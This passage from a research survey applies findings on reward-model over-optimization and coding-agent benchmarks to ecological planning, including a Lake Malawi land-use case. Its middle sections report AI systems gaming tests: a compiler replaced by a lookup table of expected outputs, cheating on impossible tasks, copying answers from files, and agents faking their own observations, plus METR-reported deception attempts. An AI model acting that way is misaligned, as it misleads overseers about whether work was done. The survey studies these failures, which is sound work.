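The researchers expected extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible for the fall, so they linked it to β. The reward model learned from ordinary answers. If longer answers were consistently better among those, it may have learned that longer is always better, and a strong search will then find answers so long that the rule fails. The experiment did not isolate this cause. Independent heavy-tailed errors, as in the survey examples, can also make the true value fall after a peak, but not below the average of a random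 choice, whereas the fitted curves have no such floor.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which selecting answers with a useful proxy can lead to a lower true score than not selecting at all. A policy writes one of three answers. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each, and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of only 0.4, but it has a feature that the proxy wrongly rewards. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the proxy ranks the two common answers correctly. Applying best-of-*n* to these numbers gives the following averages.

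| Answers compared | Chance of choosing the bad answer | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little search mostly removes the mediocre answer, but as the search grows, it mostly finds the rare bad one. A developer who tested this proxy on 20 ordinary answers would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing the bad answer.

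The experiments provide less evidence about the other two mechanisms. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. If informative answers tend to be long, for instance, a proxy that rewards length will select for extra length that adds no information, and the gold score will rise more slowly than the proxy score. The curves therefore can't show whether causal failure grows with search power, which is half of the claim about extremal and causal failures.

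They expected no adversarial Goodhart, which they defined as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, because their models were too weak for it. They warned that the formulas might break down once models became capable of it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a slight sign of something similar. Wang and Du's team audited answers whose score from one reward model exceeded the score from another by more than a set amount, and found a small excess of answers just below that threshold, similar to the excess of reported incomes just under a tax limit.

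### What moved the peak, and what didn't

Over-optimization was milder with larger reward models. For RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the models got larger. They interpreted this to mean that a better proxy mainly reduced extremal failure.

More comparisons also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. The reward models lacked information about the goal, which more training on the same comparisons couldn't provide.

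Policy size had little effect on over-optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment compared only two policies, though the result was similar with a second, larger reward model. This suggests that greater capability does not by itself make a system over-optimize more if the optimization pressure on the proxy stays the same.

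Developers usually limit that pressure with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward more the further the policy moves from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although the researchers cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

Wang and colleagues found a milder outcome with such a penalty. Their policies had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and two large reward models supplied the gold score. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold score, but the gold score had levelled off rather than collapsed. When they loosened the penalty in one exploratory run, the gold score dropped by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in the runs with the tightest penalties. The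 two studies are compatible if the penalty stopped the newer policies near the top of the curve.

The average score stayed level while behavior changed greatly. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Before RL, the two starting policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. After RL against one proxy, the rates were 97% and 100%. RL against another proxy with the same accuracy taught the policies to avoid answering, and they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither proxy could recognize a correct answer, but the first gave high scores to confident detail and the second to a show of diligence. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related result for simulated robots, whose true state the researchers could read from the simulator. Task success rose during optimization, but one kind of failure became more common. A steady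 or rising overall score is therefore weak evidence that every part of the goal is safe.

### Fresh feedback

Developers can also pause the optimization, collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers, and train a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit of doing this. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up.

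Suppose the policy travels a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds. Each round covers *d*/*k* and adds (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) to the gold score. Multiplying by *k* gives the total,

*d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

The formula for a single run over the same distance lacks the last term, so fresh feedback adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. Two rounds add 0.69β*d*, four add 1.39β*d* and eight add 2.08β*d*, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The α term stays the same, so on the researchers' interpretation fresh feedback reduces extremal failure but does not change regressional error.

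The formula becomes too optimistic as the number of rounds grows. It puts the peak *k* times as far out and *k* times as high, so enough rounds would produce an arbitrarily high gold score. Gao and colleagues noted that it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Over-optimization generally shrank from round to round, but for most variants the improvement slowed after the third, and every design still showed a little over-optimization after the fourth. These results make the assumption that α and β stay constant look doubtful, because rounds of equal length would then each add the same gain. The test is imperfect because some variants reset the policy to its starting point before each round.

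Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Restarting from the original policy was reliable, while policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

Checks during training can help as well. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of answers by replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy score had been far too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer audits carried heavier penalties. Rare audits with severe penalties were barely better than no audits. When the share of audited answers rose from 2% to 20%, independent judges preferred the policy's answers about four percentage points more often.

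### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). In their formula, the attainable gain in the gold score grows roughly as the square root of min(*K*, log *M*), where *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so the smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit.

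The reasoning treats optimization as picking one item from a long list. Every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within *K* of its starting point cannot beat the average by more than σ√(2*K*), however good its information. The data impose another limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and about all other answers the policy knows nothing, so it can expect only the average from them. The best of 2*M* draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log 2*M*) above the average. Putting the limits together gives

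gain ≤ σ√(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *p* is the probability that any given answer is a candidate for the question at hand.

More data therefore brings improvement very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 40%. More search also brings slow improvement, because the KL of best-of-*n* grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The paper recommends increasing *K* in step with log(*pM*). A smaller *K* wastes information, and a larger one lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors.

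To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new questions, they generated 8,192 answers, applied best-of-*n* with different values of *n*, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy achieved. The square root of log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, whereas a straight line in *M* explained only 57% in the main test. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the square root of log *M* still explained roughly 95% to 96%.

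The slowness is better established than the exact formula, since log *M* without the square root fitted the smallest proxies about equally well. The team also got similar results by reweighting the sampled answers to imitate ideal RL. It did not train a policy or use human labels. The gold scores in the four questions it examined closely did not follow bell curves, so the formula held up somewhat outside its assumptions.

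The bound limits the possible gain but does not predict harm. If developers increase *K* far beyond log *M*, the bound stays flat, but the policy's true score could stay near it or fall well below its starting point. The evidence for a fall comes from the β term in the earlier curves. The bound also assumes that nobody chooses the comparisons after seeing what the search has found. Surveying shortlisted sites again, or collecting feedback on a policy's newest answers, breaks that assumption and may achieve more with the same amount of data.

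### When the optimizer can reach almost anything

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does derive harm from search, but under stronger assumptions. A designer specifies a reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent learns exactly how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. The paper compares this agent with one that acts without knowledge of the world or the goal. For example, a robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a supremely capable robot maximizing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A result counts as catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold set between these two cases.

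Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the goal that the reward must contain to keep the agent above the threshold. In the simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and all outcomes have the same chance of being attainable. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the reward has to rank a long list of fallbacks correctly. If 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, the reward must contain about 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit. The requirement is inversely proportional to the chance that an outcome is attainable, and for a realistic agent that chance could be far below one in a million.

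Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a reward contains, some reward with that much information, optimized to some limited degree, does better than acting without knowledge, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good. The theorem shows that a safe middle range exists but not how to find it.

When the theorem is applied to ecosystems, its weak point is the assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Ecologists know, for example, that a lake without oxygen is bad for fish whatever else is true of it. The paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, but argues that grouping helps little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This argument seems less convincing for a broad group such as "the native fish persist",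 which managers could bring about in many different ways. If such a group is attainable in most circumstances, the theorem's large multiplier disappears. The theorem also assumes that the reward is fixed before the agent starts, and the paper suggests continually updating the reward as a possible remedy.

### From text to ecosystems

Applying these results to ecosystems is an inference, because both sets of scaling experiments used language models and treated another model's score as the true score. The closest ecological equivalent is a planner that searches for the action with the best simulated outcome. The simulator's forecast is the proxy, field data correspond to the comparisons used to train the reward model, and a more accurate simulator corresponds to a better reward model. The analogy doesn't cover a planner that maximizes hectares, since no amount of field data would change its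 objective.

The scaling results give most cause for concern when simulated plans are easy to search and field data are hard to collect. Suppose ecologists have 500 field comparisons between ways of managing wetlands, all relevant to the wetland in question, and a program searches a million simulated plans. Best-of-*n* with a million plans has a *K* of 12.8, but the data term, log(1 + 2*M*), is only 6.9. The formula therefore limits the true gain to 3.7 standard deviations, the same limit as for a search of about 2,700 plans. Searching the other 997,000 plans can raise the forecast without raising that limit. The ecologists would need about 184,000 comparisons to make full use of the larger search.

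These figures illustrate an imbalance and are not a forecast for any wetland. Ecological simulators may stay accurate further from their data than a reward model trained only on comparisons, because they contain knowledge it lacks, such as the fact that fish need oxygen. However, the gold model labelled answers by the same quantity that the researchers treated as the goal. Field ecologists usually measure only a proxy for their goal, which leaves a gap between data and goal that the experiments did not include.

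Fresh feedback is also much harder to obtain from an ecosystem. A gold model can score a terrible answer in a moment without hurting anyone, and researchers can return the policy to its original state. To collect comparable data on an extreme plan, managers would have to carry it out in a real wetland and wait at least one monitoring cycle. If the plan failed, they would have no saved copy of the wetland to restore.

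## Coding agents: capability, search budget and gaming the tests

The policies in the reward-model experiments wrote an answer and received a score. An ecosystem optimizer would act, look at the result and act again, as coding agents already do. Coding agents are language models that write a program, run it against a set of tests and revise it, often many times. The share of tests the program passes is a proxy for whether it does what the developer wanted. Tests are easy to run, so researchers can measure how far the proxy departs from the goal for models of very different ability, and find out whether more capable models game it more or less.

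### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads a common data format, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. The researchers held back a second set of tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test could require all three in one query. The specification called for such combinations, so a program that followed it would pass both sets.

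The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. On this evidence, more capable AI games its proxy less. But even the strongest models had gaps, some of them large. The agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points across the study's three search methods.

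Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between parts of a program, which multiply much faster than tests of single features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 100 features form 4,950, so tests of one feature at a time cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

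The researchers also found that the typical gap never disappeared as the agents kept searching, and that it grew with two of the three search methods. The worst gaps often grew as well. If the early programs were merely unfinished, more search should have closed the gap.

For example, one search for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate recognised the visible test programs and looked up their correct output in a 2,900-line table instead of compiling them. It scored 97% on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones. The search method kept the candidate with the highest visible score, so further search replaced the genuine compiler with the lookup table.

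An earlier study by the same team, included in the paper as an appendix, measured the effect of search on 43 tasks that involved speeding up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. After 10 steps of search, 26.4% of tasks showed a gain in the visible score but not in the hidden one, and after 100 steps 57.8% did. The team counted all of these as reward hacking, which seems too strict. If the small program takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only half a percent, which measurement noise could hide.

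### Gaming or inability

A weak model may also fail the hidden tests because it can't write a better program. When the visible pass rate is close to 100%, the gap is close to 100 minus the hidden pass rate. Ranking models by their gaps is then almost the same as ranking them by how well they program, so stronger models would be expected to have smaller gaps.

The researchers' inspection of the programs supports this objection. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Far more often, agents had missed unusual cases or built features separately that could not work together. A small gap also does not show that a program works, since some programs on the compiler task that did not work at all had a gap of zero.

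The test report misleads the developer whether the agent gamed the tests or couldn't do the work. The cause matters because a stronger model should be better able to do the work, but might game the tests just as much, or more. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that both causes are present. When they let the agents see some tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents were evidently capable of the work. On the compiler task, additional tests widened the gap by 25 points, and the researchers thought the agents had struggled to satisfy conflicting demands.

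*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes the tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. Here the trend reversed, and more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer in the study, cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks. Among Anthropic's models, however, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Inability can distort this kind of test too, but here it can make weak models look more honest than they are, because they may fail to find a way to cheat.

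### Training against a score

RL rewards a model for high scores, so it can teach gaming along with competence. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for this in eight settings, three of them involving coding. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the grading program checked only the answer's format. In another, a customer-service model had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and it could raise its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers.

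The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason, mainly with RL. The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from the output of other reasoning models. On average, exploit rates rose by 43% in the settings without coding and by 301% in those with it. Developers use many coding problems in this kind of training, so the models may have learned to exploit settings there. Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability, because the original models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit them.

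Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate of exploitation. The two Claude models exploited the settings at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

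*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded exploits separately from success, which answers much of the inability objection. An agent can produce a correct result by copying it from a file that was not part of the task. The multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs for the cause of a fault, always had an honest solution. The table gives the results for five of the 13 models. The harder versions contained the same opportunities for exploits, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

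| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, share an architecture and initial training, but the developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with RL. R1-Zero used exploits more than 20 times as often as V3. It also solved slightly more tasks, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. Thaman cautions that the models differ in all of their later training, so comparing them can't cleanly isolate the effect of RL.

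OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved almost the same share of tasks, yet on the standard tasks one used exploits in nearly 12% of cases and the other in none. Capability is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model games the tests. The difficulty of solving a task honestly seems to have a more consistent effect, since all 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions.

Flaws in the reward may matter more than RL itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares RL on tasks that rewarded cheating with RL on ordinary coding tasks. After training on the tasks that rewarded cheating, two models cheated on 52% and 13% of a set of impossible coding tasks. After ordinary coding RL, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. On another set of impossible tasks, ordinary RL reduced cheating below its rate before training.

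More search doesn't have to increase gaming either. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote the software around a language model, and an algorithm selected among the results by a numerical grade. The researchers kept the signal that guided each agent's work separate from the signal that selected among agents. On 38 cases outside the selection test, later agents gamed the score less often than earlier ones. The researchers could not identify which rewrites produced the improvement.

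### Understanding the task and pushing the score

These results are consistent if capability is treated as more than one quantity. A higher MMLU score mostly indicates that a model is better at working out what a task requires and doing it, which narrows the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. RL against a fixed, flawed score and search that keeps whatever scores highest both optimize the proxy, and can widen the gap. Of the four kinds of strength, understanding the task is closest to model accuracy, while training and searching against the score belong to search power.

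The coding results therefore support the prediction that failures grow with search power, but only where the score rewards the wrong thing. They also show that a model may not use its understanding of a task, since o3 could solve most of Thaman's tasks and still took shortcuts. Similarly, an optimizer that knew how to restore a wetland might still raise its bird count in an easier way.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models available in October 2026. Zhao and colleagues tested models as recent as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The newest models in the specification-gaming study were from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the newest Thaman tested was Opus 4.5. It would be risky to extend any of these trends to later generations, because exploit rates differ so much between models of similar ability.

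### An optimizer that can change its own measurements

In adversarial Goodhart, the optimizer itself can be the agent that manipulates the proxy. If its training rewarded high scores, it may pursue them even when they don't serve the managers' goal.

To manipulate a measurement deliberately, an agent must be able to predict how its actions will affect it. The agent must also be able to change the reading without changing what the reading is supposed to represent. A program that can only open and close a sluice, and models only water levels, has little opportunity to deliberately manipulate bird counts.

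A search can also find such an action by chance, without any model of the measurement. A program that tries thousands of camera settings and keeps the one that gives the highest bird count may end up with cameras that count each bird twice. Causal Goodhart describes this case better, because the program has intervened directly on the proxy, and repairing the cameras might be enough to stop it. An agent that understands how the cameras count could find the flaw without trying every setting and could look for another after the repair.

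The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies exploits by what they target. The simplest inflate surface features such as length or politeness, and others fabricate reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer. More capable policies can exploit the evaluator's biases, and eventually alter the tests, tools or observation channels people use to supervise them. The classification doesn't establish that every system will move through these exploits in order.

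Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a small simulated garden where an agent should water tomatoes but can also alter its own observations so that all the plants look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on a hidden score for plants it had actually watered. One version of Qwen3 scored 5.01 on both. The researchers consider the gap between GPT-5-mini's scores consistent with exploiting the observations. The gap is weaker evidence of deliberate deception, because they did not tell the models that the goal was to water tomatoes.

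In two other simulated tests, they trained smaller models with RL on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed and hidden scores, with no comparable gap between them. Afterwards, the observed score was well above the hidden one. In a boat race, models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth over one rewarded square instead of completing laps. Their observed score rose to about 22, but their hidden score ended near zero. In the other test, the larger model had a smaller gap, and the researchers had to stop its training before the training had fully settled.

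An optimizer that placed and ran the sensors used to judge it would have many opportunities to change their readings. Suppose managers reward it for the average number of frog calls per hour across a wetland's 40 pools. Half the pools have 30 calls an hour and half have 10, so the true average is 20. Ten recorders divided equally between the two kinds of pool also give an average of 20. Improving the habitat until every pool had 10% more calls would raise the recorded average to 22, while moving all ten recorders to the louder pools would raise it to 30 without adding any frogs.

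To move the recorders to the right pools, the optimizer has to know where the frogs are. A more accurate model therefore makes this failure easier, although it can reduce other Goodhart failures. Whether the optimizer can actually move the recorders depends on its reach. Without control over them, it can't move them or change their settings, but it could still improve only the pools that have one. To prevent that, the managers would have to keep some recorder locations secret or change them without warning.

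Thaman's results suggest that restricting access can greatly reduce exploits. Stricter checks, protected evaluation files, less access to other files and randomized intermediate outputs together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. Unless evaluators keep improving these protections, Thaman expects them to become less effective as models learn to find subtler exploits.

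Hiding the tests may not stop a model from gaming them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR was trying to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also shared incidents from 2026 with METR, including attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions.

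### Ecosystems have no hidden test suite

The evidence on coding agents comes from artificial tasks, and it is uncertain how relevant it is even to ordinary software work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has significant limitations. This rating does not mean that the risk is small. None of the studies achieved high external validity, the degree to which results carry over to real use.

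Applying these findings to ecosystems requires an even larger extrapolation. Zhao and colleagues could write hidden tests because each software task had a specification and a reference solution that passed every test, but managers have neither a specification nor a reference solution for a healthy wetland.

An independent survey that the optimizer cannot see is the nearest equivalent to a hidden test. It could expose the trick with the frog recorders, for example, by counting frogs at randomly chosen pools. But it could miss anything nobody had thought to measure.

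Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed all of a widely used set of more than 900 test programs, but that set checked only whether correct programs worked. It passed 97.8% of the researchers' visible tests and 83.3% of their hidden ones. Most of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected but accepted. The researchers knew to test invalid programs because the rules of C define what is invalid, but ecologists have no comparable rulebook for identifying which neglected species or process to check.

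The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps may also transfer poorly to ecosystem management. Language models have learned from a great deal of code, which helps them infer what a specification requires. Ecologists have far fewer records of how wetlands respond to intervention, so a model could program very well and still misjudge the effects of draining a pool.

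## Land-use planning in the Lake Malawi basin: what the objective leaves out

In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained an RL agent to allocate land on a map of a 25-by-25-kilometre square on the lake's western shore. The agent's objective was ecosystem-service value, the yearly worth in dollars of what ecosystems provide to people, such as food, flood control and clean water. Lake Malawi has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish found nowhere else, but the objective has no separate term for them.

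### A price for every kind of land

Yao priced each land cover by benefit transfer, which applies values estimated at some sites to other sites. The ratios between the land covers' values came from a global synthesis of more than 300 case studies. Yao set the overall level using a valuation of $554 per hectare per year for the services of the Lake Chiuta wetland in southern Malawi.

The table combines these prices with the approximate area of each land cover. Its last column, which is not from the study, shows how much the yearly total would rise if all land of that type became built area.

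| Land cover | Hectares | Value per hectare | Gain if all became built area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wetland | 15,000 | $1,136 | off limits |
| Open water | 7,500 | $554 | off limits |
| Built area | 12,500 | $295 | none |
| Crops | 2,500 | $246 | $0.12 million |
| Trees | 12,500 | $238 | $0.71 million |
| Rangeland | 5,000 | $184 | $0.56 million |
| Bare ground | 7,500 | $0 | $2.21 million |

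The Lake Chiuta figure set the price of open water, although it came from a wetland and wetlands were priced about twice as high. This affects the dollar totals but not the agent's choices, because Yao rescaled the prices to run from 0 to 1 before training, which cancels any factor common to all of them. The choices therefore depended on the global ratios, not on the local valuation.

Plummer warns in *Assessing benefit transfer* that applying one value per hectare to all land of the same cover is prone to error when the original sites poorly match the new one. Small errors matter here because an optimizer responds to the order of the prices. Crops are worth only 3% more than trees, so a 4% error in either price could reverse their order.

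The value assigned to built area may also lead to a causal failure. Much of the ecosystem-service value of existing towns might come from parks and gardens, and covering rangeland with houses would not create more of those.

### What the agent converted

Each cell of the 50×50 grid covers 25 hectares, and the agent worked on patches of 10×10 cells. In each action, it chose a cell and converted up to five hectares of it from one land cover to another. It could change the five lower-priced covers in the table but not water or wetlands. Among these five, the original version blocked only conversions that were impossible everywhere in the patch, such as taking land from a cover that no longer existed there.

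A run ended after 500 actions or after ten consecutive actions that changed nothing. A third rule would end the run if evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants return to the air, fell by more than 100%. That is impossible, so the rule could never stop the agent. The limit on actions was also loose, because 500 transfers of five hectares add up to 2,500 hectares, the area of the whole patch.

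When the agent was rewarded only for land-cover prices, it expanded built area aggressively, mainly over bare ground and rangeland, and added some crops. Yao compares the result to unconstrained urban sprawl. In the original version, forest near the water also shrank. The agent therefore concentrated on the highest-priced cover it could create. Wetland is priced almost four times as high per hectare as built area, but the rule that stopped the agent from draining wetlands also stopped it from making new ones. A more capable agent that could flood land would have had a reason to turn forest into wetland.

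The prices also suggest that a more thorough search would clear more forest. Converting a hectare to built area adds $295 to its recorded value if it was bare ground, $111 if it was rangeland and $57 if it was forest. A planner that takes the largest gains first will therefore clear the forest last, and stopping early would spare it. If the planner continues until all 40,000 convertible hectares are built area, their recorded value will rise by 44%, and a fifth of that gain will come from clearing the forest.

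Yao limited the sprawl by adding four terms to the reward. Three rewarded connected blocks of trees, of crops and of buildings, and the fourth penalized crops or buildings next to water or wetlands. With all four terms, the agent joined patches of forest and built less near the water. The towns still grew, but in clusters. The bonus for connected buildings had three times the weight of the one for connected trees, so the terms that limited the sprawl also rewarded large towns.

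The waterside penalty grows with the logarithm of the amount of development, so each new cell built along the shore adds less to it. The first fully developed cell with water on one side incurs a penalty of 3.5, in the same units as the rescaled prices. The twentieth adds only 0.24, less than the 0.26 gained by building on a cell of bare ground. A revised version of the study added a rule that blocks certain actions along the shore and does not weaken as development increases. Even with that rule, the agent produced sprawl elsewhere when it was rewarded only for the prices.

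In the original version, total ecosystem-service value rose less with the four terms than with the prices alone, because the terms limited some of the conversions that added the most value per cell. Yao also notes signs that training in the revised version ended before the agent had finished learning, so an incomplete search may explain some of the restraint in its maps. A stronger optimizer with the same reward could produce a different landscape.

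### Would the prices survive a large change?

The sprawl shows that the prices were a poor objective, but it does not demonstrate extremal Goodhart, which would require a proxy that worked for small changes and failed for large ones. Yao judged the "ecological realism" of the maps by eye and had no separate measure of the goal, such as fish numbers or water quality, that could have shown conditions improving and then getting worse. Extremal failure in this system is therefore an inference from its fixed prices.

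Yao lists those fixed prices as a limitation because they ignore diminishing returns and interactions between services. The Thünen Institute, a German research institute for forestry, farming and fisheries, explains why this matters for large changes. As a land cover becomes scarcer, losing another hectare of it does more harm, while each hectare added to the cover that replaces it brings less benefit. Researchers there and at the Technical University of Munich propose values that depend on the area of each cover.

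A simple version of their idea shows how much the two methods' results can differ. The Malawi square has about 12,500 hectares each of forest and built area. Suppose that $238 and $295 are the right values today, and that the value of one more hectare of either cover is inversely proportional to the area of that cover. The gain from building then equals the loss from clearing once about 1,340 hectares, or 11% of the forest, have been converted. Stopping there would make the land worth about $38,000 more per year than it is today.

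With fixed prices, the planner has no reason to stop clearing forest. Once it has cleared half, its accounts show a gain of $356,000 per year, while the land is actually worth $567,000 less. The reward-model experiments showed the same pattern, with the proxy rising as the true value fell. The curve here is an assumption, and the real one might be flatter or steeper. A planner whose objective used the real curve would stop in time, so a more accurate model can prevent this failure even if the search becomes stronger.

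### Attributes that the proxy omits

Values that depend on area would still leave out anything nobody has priced. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the things an objective leaves out when optimization continues without limit.

In the model, people want more of each of *L* attributes of the world. An agent receives a proxy that includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

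The first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

That final state need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable. A further theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. For any level of value *u*, however low, complete optimization of any incomplete proxy ends below *u* if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, any sufficiently extreme change must be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if the benefit of each attribute relative to the resources it uses shrinks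 towards zero as the attribute grows, and some technical conditions are also met.

The theorem assumes only that the agent eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go, regardless of how it searches. A weak optimizer that stops early may do no harm or even do good.

A hypothetical forest of 100 hectares illustrates this. Each hectare holds either native forest or a plantation, which stores one more unit of carbon than native forest does. The number of native species is 100 times the fourth root of the share of land that is still native forest, a type of curve ecologists often use to relate species to area. The managers value each species twice as much as a unit of carbon, but reward the planner only for carbon.

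| Hectares planted | Extra carbon (proxy) | Native species | Value to the managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 219 |
| 90 | 90 | 56 | 202 |
| 99 | 99 | 32 | 162 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The first 60 hectares of plantation are an improvement, because they eliminate only 20 species. The last hectare adds one unit of carbon and eliminates the remaining 32 species. The planner plants it anyway, because the proxy doesn't penalize species loss.

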